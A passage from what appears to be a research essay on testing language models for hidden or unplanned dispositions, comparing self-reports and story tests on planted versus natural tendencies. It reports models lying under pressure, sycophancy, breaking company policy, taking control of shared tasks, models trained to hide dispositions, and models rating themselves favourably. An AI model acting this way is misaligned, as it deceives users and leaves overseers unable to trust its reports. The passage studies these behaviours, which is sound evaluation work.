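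A grid's results also depend on which methods it compares. Serapio-García and colleagues used two personality questionnaires, so a model's habits in answering questionnaires could raise the agreement between them. At the other extreme, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compared two automatic methods of scoring text and found an average correlation of only .06 for the same trait. Neither method confused one trait with another, but the same would be true of two methods that assigned scores at random.

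### From planted dispositions to unplanned ones

Developers mostly worry about unintended dispositions. These may be weaker than planted ones, and may arise from many parts of training instead of a few thousand examples at the end. Emergent misalignment is an intermediate case, because researchers choose the training data but not the broader behaviour that follows. Self-ratings did fairly well in that case, at least while the behaviour was strong.

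Models' self-predictions are much less accurate when the models are ordinary ones. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested 12 models with no planted behaviours on nine sets of tasks, including tests of sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each model read a description of each situation and predicted how often it would behave in a certain way. The correlation between its predictions and its actual behaviour was only .04. Showing the model the exact test questions raised this to .24, but asking it about "capable AI agents in general" instead of itself did just as well, at .28.

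Self-reports failed even on the tasks where the models differed most, so similar behaviour across models does not fully explain the failure. On tests of demographic bias and of following policy, the correlations ran from −.11 to .08. The models also described themselves more favourably than they described AI agents in general.

These results don't contradict those of Vaugrante and colleagues, because the two studies tested different kinds of self-knowledge. Vaugrante and colleagues compared versions of a model that differed greatly in how harmful they were. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict in which situations it would misbehave more. A person may know that he has a bad temper without knowing what sets it off. However, a company deciding which tasks to give a model often needs to know which situations make it misbehave more.

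A test's failure on planted dispositions probably predicts how it will do on natural ones better than its success does. If a story test can't detect a strong tendency to take control that researchers trained into a model, there is little reason to trust it to detect a faint one that arose by itself. However, a test that fails on models trained to hide a disposition may still work on ordinary models, since few of them have been trained as deliberately as AuditBench's.

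A test's success with planted dispositions is evidence that it can detect natural ones only to the extent that the two are alike. Researchers could make them more alike by planting weaker and weaker dispositions until each test stops detecting them. Suppose the story test detects a model that takes over shared tasks 20% more often than its untrained version, but misses one that does so 5% more often. If ordinary models from different companies differ by only 3%, the story test isn't sensitive enough to compare them, however well it detected the stronger planted dispositions.
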